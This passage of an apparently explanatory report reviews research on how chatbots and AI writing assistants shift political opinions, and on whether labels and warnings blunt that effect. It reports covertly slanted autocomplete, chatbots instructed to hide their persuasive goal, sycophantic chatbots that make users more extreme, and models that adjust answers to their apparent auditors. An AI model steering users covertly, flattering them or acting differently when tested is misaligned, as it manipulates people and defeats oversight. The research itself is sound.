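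Ding and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their report that trust rose even when the links were random. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points, and random links scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random links therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because the analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

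Citations seem to make people trust an answer slightly more, and most people don't look at where the links lead. The experiment measured trust in answers, not changes in opinion, so we can't tell whether a slanted answer with links would change more minds than the same answer without them.

### The same claim in different words

Older psychology research found its largest effects from repetition, and a language model can repeat a claim in different words. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, using posts from two American disinformation campaigns. One claimed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, and the other that elites were exploiting the coronavirus for profit and power. Both campaigns had relied on many accounts posting the same text. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase these posts, which kept the meaning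 but increased the variety of words by 44%.

A preregistered experiment showed posts to three groups of Americans, 1,200 people in total. In two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated a campaign's message, as identical copies for one group and as AI paraphrases for the other. The third group saw unrelated posts. Participants then rated how true the campaign's claims were and estimated how many people agreed with them.

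The paraphrases made people think that more of the public accepted the campaign's broad story. The estimated increase was 1.7 points compared with the unrelated posts, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.2. For identical copies it was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between paraphrases and copies wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that AI paraphrasing works better than copying.

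The paraphrases did not significantly increase belief in either the exact claims (up 0.13 points on a six-point scale) or the broader story (up 0.02). Republicans' belief in the exact claims rose more than Democrats' did, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and the difference only just reached significance.

Dash and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak effect on belief. Most participants already thought the claims were false, and repetition increases belief most for statements people are unsure about. Participants also didn't judge repeated and new claims side by side, as they do in most experiments on illusory truth, so they were less likely to notice that the repeated claims were easier to process.

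Perceived agreement could still matter in the longer run, because people take other people's views into account when they form their own. A chatbot might create a similar impression of agreement without any campaign. Someone who asks it about strikes, unions and wages over several months may meet the same framing in many different wordings and come to feel that everybody says it. In the pooled studies, repeating the gist of a statement increased belief at least as much as repeating it word for word. But Dash and colleagues' participants saw posts that seemed to come from many people, while a chatbot user knows that every answer has the same source.

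### Whether facts and framing do the work instead

The main rival explanation is that chatbots change opinions through what they tell people, and that fluent prose adds little. Walter Quattrociocchi, who runs a data laboratory at the University of Rome La Sapienza, combines both explanations. Commenting on the large persuasion experiments, he concludes that "the mechanism driving influence is not understanding, but volume and fluency".

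Those experiments are better evidence for the effect of the number of claims than for the effect of fluency. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people more when they made more factual claims. All of their models wrote fluently, so fluency probably does not explain why some prompts worked better than others. Telling the models to use facts persuaded people more than telling them to use stories, even though a reply full of statistics is probably harder to read than a story. In the experiments with conspiracy believers, the conversations had much less effect when the model had to argue without evidence, and nothing suggests that its prose became less fluent.

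The history experiment makes a similar point about framing. GPT-4o wrote both the liberal and the conservative summaries, presumably with equal polish, and their readers still ended up about 0.4 SD apart. Ease of reading has no political direction, so it can't by itself move anyone to the left or right. At most, it can make readers accept more of whatever slant the text already has. (The comparison with Wikipedia is less clean, because GPT-4o's default summaries may have been easier to read as well as more liberal.)

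Fluency may still make slanted text more believable. If every version of a chatbot writes equally smoothly, comparing the versions can't show how much smoothness adds to their persuasiveness. Perhaps all the models would have persuaded fewer people if they had written badly.

Experiments on chatbots and other AI text show that laypeople struggle to spot well-written fabrications, that repeated rewriting can make a text more credible, and that citations raise trust a little. None of them shows that a slanted answer changes opinions more because it is easy to read. That claim is a plausible inference from older research on single statements, in which ease alone had an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations on judgements of truth. Political opinions may respond less than guesses about obscure facts, such as the location of Osorno.

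A direct test would compare the liberal and conservative summaries of the Seattle strike with clumsy versions that keep the same facts, order and loaded words. If readers' opinions ended up 0.4 SD apart after the smooth summaries and 0.3 SD apart after the clumsy ones, ease of reading would account for the remaining 0.1 SD. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, more than six times as many as took part in the original experiment.

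## Whether people take on opinions by writing with an AI's suggestions

People who read a slanted answer can think of it as the chatbot's opinion. That is harder in co-writing, where a model suggests how to continue a text while someone is writing it. For example, a writer types "In my view" and pauses, grey words appear after the cursor, and pressing Tab adds them to the text. Many email programs and word processors now offer these suggestions. A writer who accepts a slanted suggestion makes it part of their own text, and may then infer their opinion from what they have written.

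### Talking oneself into an opinion

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people come to believe what they say. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes two earlier studies by Janis and King, who had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved towards that view, and did so more than the opinions of people who only heard a speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up arguments, which is now called self-persuasion.

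Leon Festinger had a different explanation, which he called cognitive dissonance. This is the discomfort of having two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "I believe this" and "I have just told someone the opposite". Changing the belief relieves the discomfort. Someone with a good excuse for the statement, such as a large payment, should feel less discomfort and change their belief less. To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs, then paid some of them to tell the next student that it had been fun. Students later rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who told nobody anything. Each group had only 20 people.

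A much larger experiment supports only part of this. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories. Some wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. They became more favourable to the policy, by 0.31 standard deviations, than people who wrote about something else. Reminding them that they were free to refuse made no difference, although dissonance theory predicts that it would increase the change. People who wrote against their own views felt more uncomfortable, but the most uncomfortable among them tended to like the policy less. Writing for a side therefore seems to shift opinions modestly, but the reason is unclear.

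People writing these essays had to think of the arguments themselves, whereas autocomplete supplies them. Accepting a suggestion therefore resembles reading out a prepared speech, which had the weaker effect in the studies by Janis and King. But nobody tells users of a writing assistant which side to take, so they can't dismiss what they wrote as an exercise.

### The first test, on social media

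In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts, sentence by sentence.

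People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants may simply have pasted in the assistant's sentences, so the survey they took afterwards is better evidence of their opinions. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on survey answers was 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one. The effect on the posts was 0.5 SD, so much of the slant in what people wrote apparently did not carry over to their opinions.

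Paid participants have an obvious reason to press the tab key and finish early. But on average they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted posts. Those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, still showed about half as large an effect. (People chose their own pace, so this comparison can't tell us exactly how much haste contributed.)

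Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because they worried that people would stick to their first answer. Afterwards, they asked participants what they had thought before it, and found that the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 SD. If people misremember their earlier opinion like this, they will have trouble noticing that it changed.

### Five more issues

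The same group then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. The final survey also asked about unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

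The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers measured everyone's opinions weeks before the writing task. GPT-4 wrote the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began with "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

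In the first experiment, people who had the suggestions were almost half a point closer, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the assistant's position than the control group. In the second, people who had the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not move. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

Almost half a point is a large shift for one short essay. It is about as large as the shift after an open argument for or against universal basic income, and more than four times the 0.1-point difference between readers of GPT-4o's default history summaries and readers of Wikipedia. The coverage doesn't include a standardised effect, but the standard deviation (SD) on a scale from 1 to 5 can't exceed 2, so the effect must be at least about 0.2 SD. With a more typical SD of 1.2, it would be nearly 0.4 SD.

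About three quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers expected a warning to help, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". In the second experiment, they told some people before the task that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted measurably less than those of people who weren't told.

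The warnings may still have helped a little. If the 1,097 people were split evenly among a control group, a group with no warning and two groups with warnings, each group had about 270 people. If the suggestions had an effect of 0.4 SD, a warning that removed a quarter of it would go undetected more often than not. So the result doesn't clearly conflict with the experiment in which a warning about a chatbot's party leaning cut its persuasive effect by about a quarter.

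### Whether the writing does the persuading

Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude from the list's weaker effect that part of the influence comes from people putting the biased views into their own writing. The comparison can't quite establish this, because the people who read the list also wrote an essay and could have used the list's arguments in it. The comparison tests whether arguments persuade people more when they see them while writing than when they read them beforehand.

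Suggestions differ from a list in several ways. A suggestion appears when the writer has paused, perhaps stuck for words, and it fits the half-finished sentence. More suggestions keep coming, whereas people can skim a list once and forget it. Perhaps the suggestions were more persuasive only because people read them more carefully. A better experiment would show everyone the same suggestions at the same moments, but prevent half of them from accepting the suggestions with the tab key or typing them out by hand.

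In the first experiment, about 30% of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted anyway, which is harder to explain by self-persuasion. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted nothing probably started out further from its position than the control group did. If so, comparing them with the control group understates how far they moved. Some may have put the suggestions into their own words, which would still count as writing the slanted view, and others may just have read them.

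Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She suggests three candidates. Two are cognitive dissonance and self-perception, in which people infer their opinion from what they have written, as an observer would. Neither explains a shift in someone who wrote nothing slanted. The third, biased scanning, does explain it, because the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when people take the survey. Similarly, older research on role play found that people moved towards a position they expected to defend even though they never got to argue for it.

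Jakesch and colleagues thought new information was unlikely to fully explain their experiment's results, partly because the posts were slanted from the first sentence, while arguments should convince people gradually. This is weak evidence, because the assistant also helped with the first sentence, so the posts could have been slanted from the start even if the writers' opinions changed later.

Suggestions can affect judgements about people as well as policies. In one experiment, apparently the one described in the University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked*, participants evaluated a woman called Jennifer and a man called John with the help of AI suggestions. When the suggestions gave Jennifer stereotypically male traits, participants rated her as more competent and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her.

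### Stronger suggestions than ordinary software gives

In all the opinion experiments, the researchers chose the slant and made it strong. Judges rated 86% of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions about social media as supporting the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues say that they wanted to find out what such assistants could do, and that most real products would be less one-sided.

The researchers at first put one hidden instruction before the participant's text to keep the model to its side. But when a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the model followed the participant, so they had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. This suggests that an assistant without such instructions would mostly continue in the direction the writer had already taken. It could still introduce slant when the writer hasn't taken a side, as after "In my view".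 But ordinary autocomplete seems more likely to strengthen clear opinions than to change them.

Neither team measured how long the shifts last. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured baseline opinions weeks before the writing but gave the final survey right after it. If biased scanning explains the shifts, they might fade quickly as the arguments stop coming to mind. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, but they also noted that people use real assistants repeatedly.

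### From the writer to the reader

Writing with an AI assistant can affect people who never use one, because they read what its users write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied this using ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which were not instructed to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. A model turned one of these into a new paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion.

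People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually not by much. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did, on scales from 0 to 100. All three models had similar effects. The effects were largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, and still about half as large when it improved or rewrote a full paragraph.

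These changes do not necessarily misrepresent the writers. Röttger and colleagues measure them against each person's own paragraph, but someone who struggles to write may sound less sure than they are. When people preferred the AI version, they said about half the time that it reflected their opinion better. Still, most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, and warning them that it tends to do so did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

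Software that generated several drafts and picked the one closest to the writer's likely stance cut the added extremity by about half. But it also made the writers seem less confident and clear, and they preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Developers who want people to like their writing assistant therefore have little reason to make this change.

Two further studies tested how the paragraphs affect readers. In one, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author. In the other, 7,996 people rated a political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about it. The table shows the advantage of AI paragraphs over the writers' own.

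| | All paragraphs | AI changed impressions little | AI changed impressions a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money entrusted (pence) | 1.56 | 0.58 | 2.49 |
| Extra shift towards the paragraph's side (points) | 1.41 | Not significant | 2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues think the distortions explain why readers trust the AI text and change their minds. The studies don't settle this, because nobody randomly assigned the amount of distortion. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph is easy to improve on. The overall advantage of 1.41 points doesn't have this problem, because each AI paragraph was compared with one written by the same person.

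This effect differs from the one in the autocomplete experiments. If AI help makes people on both sides sound more extreme and more persuasive, it could push their readers apart without moving the average to the left or right. People would shift toward the same side overall only if the suggestions also favoured that side. Jakesch and colleagues add that co-written posts can end up in later models' training text, and those models would then learn an earlier model's slant from posts that people published as their own opinions.

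## Whether users notice the slant, and whether warnings protect them

About three quarters of the people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete thought its suggestions were balanced. If chatbot users are like them, slant goes unchallenged unless somebody points it out. Users who notice slant can limit its influence by giving the answer less weight, as readers can with a newspaper that supports a known party, but people can also notice slant and still fail to allow for it.

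### Slant that agrees with the user

Many people see a political lean in chatbots. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. So Democrats can notice slant towards their own side, at least when researchers ask them to judge answers.

Slant seems to be harder to notice in a conversation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked about politics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their opinions. Participants viewed the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. Yet the chatbots that agreed made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one side's facts.

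In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), news readers also detected biased wording less accurately in statements that matched their politics, and visual markers of bias didn't remove the problem. Recognising that a chatbot shares their politics may lead people to trust it more. Across five studies in the United States and Germany, *When AI is (not) in your camp* found that conservatives trust conservative chatbots more and liberals trust liberal ones more.

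Suppose a left-leaning answer would move everyone two points to the left, but conservatives notice the slant and discount half of it. Conservatives then move one point left and liberals move two. If the groups are the same size, the average still moves 1.5 points left, and the groups end up one point further apart.

Conservatives might not discount it, though. Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised their chatbot's bias were no less influenced by it than people who didn't, although this comparison is only correlational. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were less likely to accept an assistant's false claims than another assistant's true ones. But unless they got feedback on who had been right, they later trusted the assistant that made false claims as much as others trusted the one that made true claims. Perhaps they were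 confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. With slant, users may never get such feedback, because there is no correct number of sentences to write about a warehouse fire.

### Labels that identify the author as AI

The simplest remedy is a label. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system.

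For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages were the same in all three groups.

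The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96, which is good evidence that the label didn't remove even a fifth of the effect. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Most people believed the labels, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, the AI label's full wording was "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which is partly a recommendation.

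In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plain "AI-generated" label by having 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, although the label appeared on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout. The label probably didn't reduce the effect because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one.

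In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 SD in one experiment and 0.25 SD in another. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded the scene, so learning that a model made the picture removes that evidence. But learning that a model wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is.

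Some texts are exceptions too. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Readers may care more about who wrote a text when it concerns their health.

### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a warning about politics. They first looked for Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each of the 2,144 participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about one such belief. The researchers told the model to argue for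 the economists' view and to stay truthful.

Just before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- Control: a blank waiting screen.
- General notice: AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, so treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word.
- Light party warning: the training data contains a lot of material from the other party's side, and the answers may lean that way.
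- Heavy party warning: a similar text, plus facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The warnings therefore cut persuasion by 23% (interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%). These intervals are wide, so the photograph and the facts about Altman may have added nothing. The general notice made a difference of only 0.03 points, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the earlier version of the paper.

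The heavy warning reduced persuasion on four of the six topics and had almost no effect on the other two. This is weak evidence that the warning's effect depends on the topic. Each group had only about 90 people per topic on average, none of the differences between topics was significant, and people could discuss only a belief they already held. Someone who believes in rent control probably differs in many ways from someone who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves.

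People who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group, as we would expect if the warning made them feel their party was under attack.

The warning reduced the chatbot's influence both on Republicans, who read that its training data leaned left, and on Democrats, who read that it leaned right. Both groups talked with the same model under the same instructions, so a politician can weaken a chatbot's influence by calling it biased, whether or not it is. Trump has often called AI "woke", and Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

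### A warning that someone may be using the chatbot to persuade

A third kind of notice is about what a chatbot may be used for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) uses a notice only a few sentences long. It tells people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

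In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Across both experiments, warning people reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

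The size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. The warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.06 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.42 points. That ratio is 24%, half the headline figure. The averages give different weight to the two experiments and their topics, so 24% isn't the correct answer either, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that a warning halves persuasion.

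Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a reduction of similar size with a more specific notice. Another of their groups saw the "AI-generated" label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Attitudes in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two. People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They also sent slightly more messages than the control group, so they weren't just leaving early.

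### Why the results differ

| Notice | Where it appeared | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote this (Gallegos and colleagues) | With a written argument | None detected |
| This is AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during a conversation | None detected |
| AI may be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Before a conversation | None detected |
| AI may favour the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Before a conversation | 23% or 28% lower |
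| AI can be used to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Before a conversation | About 48% lower |
| This chatbot's goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during a conversation | About 50% lower |

The notices that worked gave people a reason to expect a one-sided case when they had not expected one before. Most people know that a chatbot is a machine, and many have seen the small print saying it can make mistakes, but they may not suspect that its answers are meant to change their minds. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a finding that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so resist them less.

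This would also explain why one general warning failed and another succeeded. The failed warning described a flaw that AI companies were trying to fix, while the successful one described a motive. But nobody has compared the two wordings in the same experiment. The topics, models and instructions all differed across the experiments, so the percentages in the table are not a strict ranking.

Some disclaimers may even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one participant became more confident in the information because a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A banner at the top of AI text influenced people no more than having no disclaimer at all, perhaps because users have learned to ignore banners.

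Timing doesn't explain why some warnings worked and others failed, since those that failed came at least as early as those that worked. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings made no measurable difference whether they came before or after the task, perhaps because the writers had no opponent to argue against. Stealth persuasion is similarly hard to argue with, and people exposed to it for eight weeks rated their assistant only slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs.

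All the notices in the table were tested with a text or chatbot that argued for a position. Latent bias is harder to warn about, because there is no instruction to disclose. An honest notice about it would have to resemble the general notice, which did almost nothing, or the light party warning, which removed about a quarter of the effect. For deliberate steering, the most effective notice depends on the honesty of the people doing the steering. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. They also expect the disclosures to become less effective as people get used to them.

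### More accurate, or only more distrustful

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued truthfully for the experts' view, so people who resisted its arguments because of the warning ended up less accurate. Among participants who had strongly held a mistaken belief, 34.4% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy warning. The party warning contained no information about taxes or rent that could have helped participants judge the arguments.

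The heavy warning also lowered trust in chatbots in general by 0.10 SD and willingness to use AI to challenge one's own views again by 0.20 SD. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust, which suggests that a warning about persuasion is more targeted. But they tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

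If a warning reduces every shift in opinion equally, its value depends on how reliable the chatbot is. Suppose a chatbot argues for the truth in eight conversations out of ten and against it in two, and each conversation moves someone 10 points. The net movement is 60 points towards the truth, and a warning that cuts every shift by 28% reduces this to about 43. If the chatbot argued for the truth in only three conversations out of ten, the same warning would help, because it would reduce the net movement away from the truth from 40 points to about 29.

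Doubt can also give people an excuse to keep the beliefs they prefer. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an automated fact-checker to be right about 70% of the time. After it corrected a piece of misinformation, how much they still endorsed the claim depended heavily on their earlier opinion of the issue. The researchers think the expected error rate made the corrections easy to dismiss.

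Neither of these two warning experiments tested whether a warning makes people more discerning. To test that, researchers would have to show people the warning before both sound and misleading arguments and check whether it weakens the misleading ones more.

### People who know more about AI

Fisher and colleagues found that people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less affected by the biased chatbots. These people may also have differed in education or confidence, so the knowledge itself may not have protected them.

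In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught 274 people about AI in a randomised experiment. About half played the part of a language model in a tutorial, predicting words and then choosing between answers, as in post-training. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then used a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended hotels.

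The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 49%. Persuasion succeeded less often for both the charity and the malicious request, so some of the resistance was to a legitimate appeal. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43, compared with $61). This may reflect better judgement, but the groups were small, and none of the tasks involved a political opinion.

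Other traits made little difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that their warnings worked better on strong partisans, people who already distrusted AI, or those who said they knew the topic well. In the labelling experiment, Gallegos and colleagues examined five characteristics and found a difference only for age. Older people responded about 3 points less favourably to a message with the AI label than to the same message with the human expert's label.

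## Whether an answer can be neutral, and how slant is measured and reduced

Warnings have mostly worked against chatbots that argue openly, and people often overlook slant that agrees with them. Reducing the slant of ordinary answers is therefore largely up to AI companies, who first have to decide what a neutral answer would be. Researchers and companies use at least four standards:

- Equal treatment: people on opposite sides get equally good help when they make mirror-image requests.
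- Public opinion: the chatbot's answers are spread across the possible positions in the same proportions as the public's opinions.
- Evidence: the chatbot follows the best evidence, whichever side that helps.
- Abstention: the chatbot gives information but takes no side.

### Rent control by each standard

Suppose a city is about to vote on capping rents, and a local poll finds 60% in favour, 30% against and 10% unsure. Most economists disagree that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. But their expertise doesn't settle how voters should weigh a current tenant's security against a flat that a developer never builds.

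Under equal treatment, a tenant who asks for an essay supporting the rent cap and a landlord who asks for one opposing it should get essays of similar length, care and force. But the evidence on housing supply favours the landlord's side, so the chatbot has to either play that evidence down or give the tenant a weaker essay, or one with an awkward caveat. Equal treatment also gives little guidance when someone asks whether the city should cap rents. Phan and colleagues would let the chatbot answer no, provided it applied the same reasoning to policies that conservatives like.

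A chatbot that matched public opinion would tell 60 of every 100 users that the cap is a good idea and 30 that it is a bad one. Each user would read only one opinion, chosen by chance. Reporting the poll in every answer would be more informative, but a poll doesn't show whether a cap would work. The developer also has to choose which public to match. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* explains that Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the US population as a whole and with at least 60 groups within it, and no single set of answers can match all of them.

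Under the evidence standard, the chatbot would answer that a cap will probably not improve supply but may protect people who already have a home, and that the choice depends on which matters more to the voter. Supporters of the cap could fairly complain that this answer opens with their opponents' best argument.

A chatbot that abstains, listing the arguments and leaving the verdict to the user, still makes choices that can favor one side. It has to decide which argument to put first, how much space to give each, and whether to mention the economists. Its decision about the economists will help one side or the other. A chatbot could avoid these choices by refusing to discuss rents at all, but OpenAI counts a refusal without a valid reason as a form of bias.

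So no answer about the cap satisfies all four standards. But some answers fail any reasonable standard, such as Grok's replies about baseball that brought up "white genocide". Companies can remove that kind of slant without first agreeing on what neutrality is.

### Forcing a choice

The easiest way to measure slant is to give a model a list of multiple-choice questions. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in almost 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47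 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model's choices followed local opinion.

These figures show which way each model leans but not how strongly. In the earlier example, a model that gave "riot" a probability of 0.7 wrote it every time at temperature 0. Similarly, a model that favoured Democrats by 55 to 45 could name the Democrat in nearly every race.

Few users tell a chatbot not to hedge, either. A week later, researchers at Princeton sent questions about voting through real people's ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of the 576 answers recommended a candidate outright, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). OpenAI had objected that Convovo used a developer interface and that its results did not reflect ChatGPT. The Princeton result supports that objection, although the two studies also worded their questions differently.

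Another weakness of questionnaires is that a model's answers can depend on who seems to be asking. Cues about a user's politics moved six models' survey answers, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* argues that models also adapt to hints about who is testing them. Part of the lean found in a standard audit would then come from the model fitting its answers to the auditor's apparent views.

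### Grading answers and comparing pairs

Researchers can instead let the model write freely and have people or another model grade the text. This is closer to what users read, but the result depends on the grader. In the invented example of the dockers' march, a grader who hasn't heard of the wage cut won't notice when an answer leaves it out. Omission is therefore the hardest form of slant to grade, especially on obscure subjects.

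A grader can also be slanted. Suppose an answer should score −1 on a scale where negative numbers are liberal, but the grader treats −0.8 as neutral. The answer then scores −0.2 and looks almost balanced. Adding a second grader doesn't help if it learned from similar text and treats the same point as neutral.

Comparing two answers avoids much of the problem of defining neutrality. If the same grader rates both, any constant error in its idea of neutral cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. Paired-prompt tests use this method by giving the model opposing requests on one topic, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one supporting the Republicans'. The grader then looks for differences in length, depth and willingness to comply.

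But many questions, such as "What happened in the Seattle General Strike?", have no opposite version. Shu and colleagues found liberal framing in the default summaries GPT-4o wrote in response to questions like that. A model can also pass by giving two equally poor answers. Using the method means assuming that both sides deserve equally good essays, which is reasonable for the rent cap but not for the claim that vaccines cause autism.

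### Asking people from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked ordinary people to judge how slanted models' answers were. As Harrison describes, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. Participants also suggested questions they would ask a model, and the researchers added some of these. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people compared the models head to head without knowing which was which, and made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

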